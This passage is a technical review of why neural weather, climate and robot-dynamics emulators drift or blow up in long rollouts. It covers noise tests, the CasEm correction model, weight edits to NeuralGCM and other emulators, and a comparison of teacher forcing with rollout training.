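All four models that blew up had too much fine-scale energy beforehand. SFNO and DLESyM also had too much but did not blow up, so the excess does not always lead to blow-up. The order can differ between variables, and FuXi's near-surface temperature blew up on day 5, a week before its fine-scale energy passed the limit. In GraphCast and AIFS, the excess began in the finest waves and spread to intermediate ones, as the 2023 argument predicts, even though GraphCast was an exception to that argument.

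Lehmann and colleagues then added noise to each variable in the starting state, with a standard deviation equal to that variable's standard deviation. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and then produced realistic weather, while GraphCast's difference from the rollout without added noise grew exponentially. With ten times as much noise, SFNO also diverged, but Aurora did not. Similar tests on small systems push a state off the attractor and check whether the model brings it back.

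Their retraining experiments changed one feature at a time. Removing the skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, raised the validation loss by about 5 per cent in a small SFNO and 11 per cent in a small Aurora. But near-surface temperature lost its seasonal cycle after 78 days in the SFNO and 8 days in the Aurora. The models' long-term behaviour also depends partly on inputs they don't predict, such as the date. When Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS a January atmosphere with a June date, both switched to June weather within days.

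### How long current emulators run

Climate emulators, which usually have coarser grids than weather models, now run far longer than the models of 2023. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of 1,000 years, or about 365,000 daily steps. The global average of atmospheric water, about 24 millimetres, had a trend of less than 0.05 millimetres over the whole run. *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (2025) tests generative emulators, which draw each new state at random from a learned distribution, on data from the climate simulator PlaSim. *ArchesClimate* (2025) uses a 50-year run as a stability test. The figures for DLESyM and NeuralGCM come from *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026), which cites the developers'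 results.

| Emulator | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACE2.5-ERA5 | 1,000 years | Stable with all four training seeds |
| ACE2-ERA5, its predecessor | 1,000 years | Stable |
| DLESyM, original version | 1,000 years | Almost no global drift |
| Generative emulators of PlaSim | 100 years | All stable |
| ArchesClimate | 50 years | Stable, and followed the warming trend |
| NeuralGCM, 2.8° grid | 40 years | 22 of 37 runs stable |

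ACE2-ERA5 is evidence against spectral bias being a universal cause of instability. It retains only 36 per cent of the fine-scale power in rainfall, yet it ran for 1,000 years. Its average near-surface temperatures were also about as accurate as those of ACE2.5-ERA5, which retains 86 per cent. These percentages describe only rainfall, so ACE2-ERA5 may represent other variables in more detail.

The 1,000-year ACE runs also received sea temperatures and sea ice from a repeating annual cycle, so the ocean could not drift and kept pulling the air above it towards realistic values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noted that such conditions help keep an emulator stable, though nobody had studied why. The original DLESyM predicts its own ocean, so its 1,000-year simulation is a harder test in this respect. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* proves that its generative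 emulator is stable, including under outside forcing. The proof uses a Foster–Lyapunov condition, which requires an energy-like function to fall on average whenever the state is far from its normal range. The motion can still be chaotic within that range.

More data can also remove an instability. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes a network that calculates cloud processes inside a conventional climate model. A version trained on 5 million samples crashed after about 1.3 years, as the high latitudes became too cold and the tropics too warm. All later versions were trained on more data and remained stable in runs of several years to a decade. By contrast, more recordings made the rollouts unstable for the magnetic pendulum, and extra frames of the same kind barely helped in the turbulence experiment. The additional cloud samples may have covered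 conditions that the first set lacked.

A stable emulator can still respond wrongly to a changed climate. McGibbon and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level in ACE2.5-ERA5 while the sea warmed as observed, and the warming trend from 1980 to 2019 fell by about half. This drop is too large, because a warmer sea should heat the land even without more carbon dioxide. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models over 1979 to 2024 and found that some underestimated the warming, and that the models' predictions differed from one another when the sea was 2 or 4 degrees warmer. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) reports that one emulator reproduced a regular cycle of stratospheric winds only during its training years. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) treats robustness to a changed climate as a separate requirement from stability,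 and tests that robustness using the change of seasons.

### CasEm

*CasEm* (Li, Ding and Li, 2026) reduces drift by adding a second, much simpler model, whose forecasts of a few large-scale averages correct the main emulator. The main emulator never influences the simple model, so the emulator's errors cannot accumulate there.

For climate, the averages are the amounts of water in eight atmospheric layers in each cell of a 12 × 24 grid. The simple model combines a seasonal cycle, a trend and a linear forecast of slow deviations from both. The version for the emulator Spherical DYffusion advances four days at a time and corrects the water fields every 12 days. Neither emulator needs retraining.

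The data were 11 ten-year runs of a physics-based atmospheric model, ten for fitting the simple model and one for the main test. The errors are relative to each variable's natural variation.

| Emulator | Error in the 10-year mean | With CasEm | Day-by-day error | With CasEm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.158 | 0.053 (−66.6%) | 0.941 | 0.791 (−15.9%) |
| Spherical DYffusion | 0.079 | 0.042 (−46.3%) | 0.816 | 0.793 (−2.8%) |

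The ACE figures come from a single rollout, and those for Spherical DYffusion are averages over 25 random rollouts of the same test case. Results were similar from four starting dates, but all four dates lay on that one test trajectory. On the ten runs used for fitting, the mean error fell by 62.4 and 43.2 per cent. Day-by-day error improved less, as expected for a chaotic system. Both emulators were already stable, so this experiment shows a reduction in drift but provides little evidence about blow-up.

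The evidence on blow-up comes from smaller systems in the same paper. One is the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a population that spreads and grows until it reaches a maximum size, so a prediction that grows without limit is clearly wrong. After 1,000 steps, a Fourier neural operator had an average error of 744, and CasEm reduced it to 0.018. With a convolutional network, CasEm only slowed the growth.

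CasEm's accuracy depends on which averages the simple model predicts. In a test on 12 trajectories of this equation, CasEm's error was 176 when the simple model predicted waves up to wavenumber 4, and 0.019 when it predicted waves up to wavenumber 16. Extending the range to 32 raised the error to 0.063 because the extra waves were harder to predict. Li and colleagues also let the main emulator influence the simple model. This never improved the long forecasts and sometimes made them worse than forecasts with no correction.

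### Editing the weights of a trained emulator

Pantiukhin and colleagues directly changed the weights of trained emulators. Under human supervision, language-model agents scaled groups of weights, measured the effect on the forecast and compared selected edits with random ones.

The clearest test of instability used NeuralGCM, which combines equations for large-scale air flow with a network for small-scale processes. In the first runs, a version with a 1.4° grid broke down after about four months. The failure was traced to winds in the upper atmosphere, which the network was amplifying. Halving the six columns of weights that update winds on the three highest levels kept wind disturbances below the instability threshold for a year. After each of three random changes of the same size to the same columns, instability still appeared within 110 days. Setting the columns to zero also failed, because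 wind speeds then exceeded 150 metres per second. The columns apparently provide some necessary control as well as the harmful amplification.

For longer runs, the edit had to be combined with a correction that the developers had designed to stop air pressure from drifting. With both, seven runs lasted between 5 and 11 years. Six started from the same 1995 state with different random seeds, and one started from 2015. In a separate 20-year test with the pressure correction, all six edited runs stayed within broad limits, while none of the six unedited runs did so beyond four years. Pantiukhin and colleagues chose those limits after the runs. Some edited runs developed a false cold region over the North Pole. In two of them, which used the same seed, the lower stratosphere was about 11 degrees too cold by the tenth year.

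The other edits addressed drift and bias. In a later version of DLESyM, changes to the ocean network reduced the global temperature error by 35 to 38 per cent in five runs, but each edited run failed 9 to 26 of 80 climate checks. In Pangu-Weather, an edit reduced the average cold bias after 60 days from 2.09 to 0.78 degrees over 24 starting dates. Adding a constant amount of warming after every step worked at least as well in ten-day tests, so the edit may only have offset the bias. No edit to the seven weather models tested for ten-day accuracy met the standard set in advance.

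One-step tests were also a poor guide to which edits would work. Pantiukhin and colleagues recorded the pattern of changes that each of six edits to ACE2-ERA5 produced after six hours. Within a month, four of the edits produced a pattern closer to another edit's six-hour pattern than to their own.

### A walking robot and a balancing robot

The Robotic World Model is a recurrent network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot, so that a controller can be trained on the predictions. Its developers, Li, Krause and Hutter, reported that training on rollouts gives better long forecasts than teacher forcing. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the network and tested this claim on ten 20-second recordings with 50 measurements per second. These recordings amount to 0.13 per cent of the original training data.

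Singh held out each recording once, trained three networks per method for each split, and tested them on 20 non-overlapping trajectories. Averaged over a rollout of 368 steps, or about 7 seconds, teacher forcing's error was 5.9 times that of rollout training. Rollout training had the lower error on all ten recordings, although its training horizon was only eight steps. After one step, teacher forcing had a slightly lower error overall, but it was better on only six of the ten recordings.

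A more detailed comparison used four trajectories from two recordings. The model trained with teacher forcing had an error of 3.8, compared with 0.94 for always predicting the average state and 0.54 for the model trained on rollouts. Two other designs, an ordinary feedforward network and a transformer, diverged under teacher forcing and did worse than the average state even with rollout training. A third diverged even with rollout training. Singh did not tune these alternatives and warns that the last failure may come from the reimplementation. All the results are for one robot and one way of walking.

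*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* finds a similar reversal in recordings of one robot, the Mini Wheelbot, which balances like a unicycle. The paper compares six training losses on the same network, and the table gives median errors for four of them. CRPS is a score for probabilistic forecasts that penalises large errors less severely than the usual likelihood.

| Training loss | Squared error after one step | Error after 100 steps |
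|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, teacher forcing | 0.005 | 0.371 |
| CRPS, teacher forcing | 0.005 | 0.200 |
| Kernel density, rollouts | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| CRPS, rollouts | 0.010 | 0.021 |

The models with the best one-step predictions degraded or diverged in long rollouts. The model trained on 40-step rollouts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) had one-step errors twice as large, but it stayed accurate for up to 700 steps. Training on rollouts was not always enough to prevent divergence. With the kernel-density loss, training diverged at horizons above 60 steps, while with CRPS it remained stable up to 100, the longest tested.

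Robot recordings are stable because a controller keeps correcting the machine, whereas a damped pendulum settles by itself. A rollout that uses recorded commands lacks that correction, because the commands do not respond to the predicted state. Even a perfect model of a balancing robot would then amplify a small error. For the upright pendulum in the first section, such an error grows about 18-fold every second. A diverging prediction for the Wheelbot is therefore weaker evidence of a false instability than one for a system that settles by itself.

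The controller calculated the recorded commands from the robot's true state, so the commands contain information about that state. Rollout training may also succeed because the model learns to use this information to correct its own predictions. That would help with replaying recordings, but perhaps not with testing a new controller.

### The same failure or a similar one

Blow-up in the weather models is the closest match to blow-up in the small systems. The real atmosphere stays bounded, the models predict single steps well, and the growth often starts in fine waves that contribute little to the training loss. Changing a few weights in NeuralGCM prevented the breakdown without any new data, so chaos alone cannot explain the failure.

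It is less certain that the training data play the same role in weather models as in the small systems. The recordings in Balogh and colleagues' experiment contained practically no information about the decaying variables. Fine atmospheric waves are weak but never disappear, so a network could in principle learn how they behave. Some weather-model failures may also have causes that the small systems lack. In AIFS, for example, the 500-hectopascal height blew up at the poles, where the lines of a latitude–longitude grid converge.

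A direct test would disturb a neural weather model and a physics-based model in the same way and compare how quickly each disturbance grows. The physics-based model only approximates the atmosphere, but the comparison would show whether the network amplifies small-scale waves that should decay. For robots, the equivalent test is to run the same controller on the learned model and on the real robot. If the robot stays upright while the model predicts a fall, the instability comes from the model.
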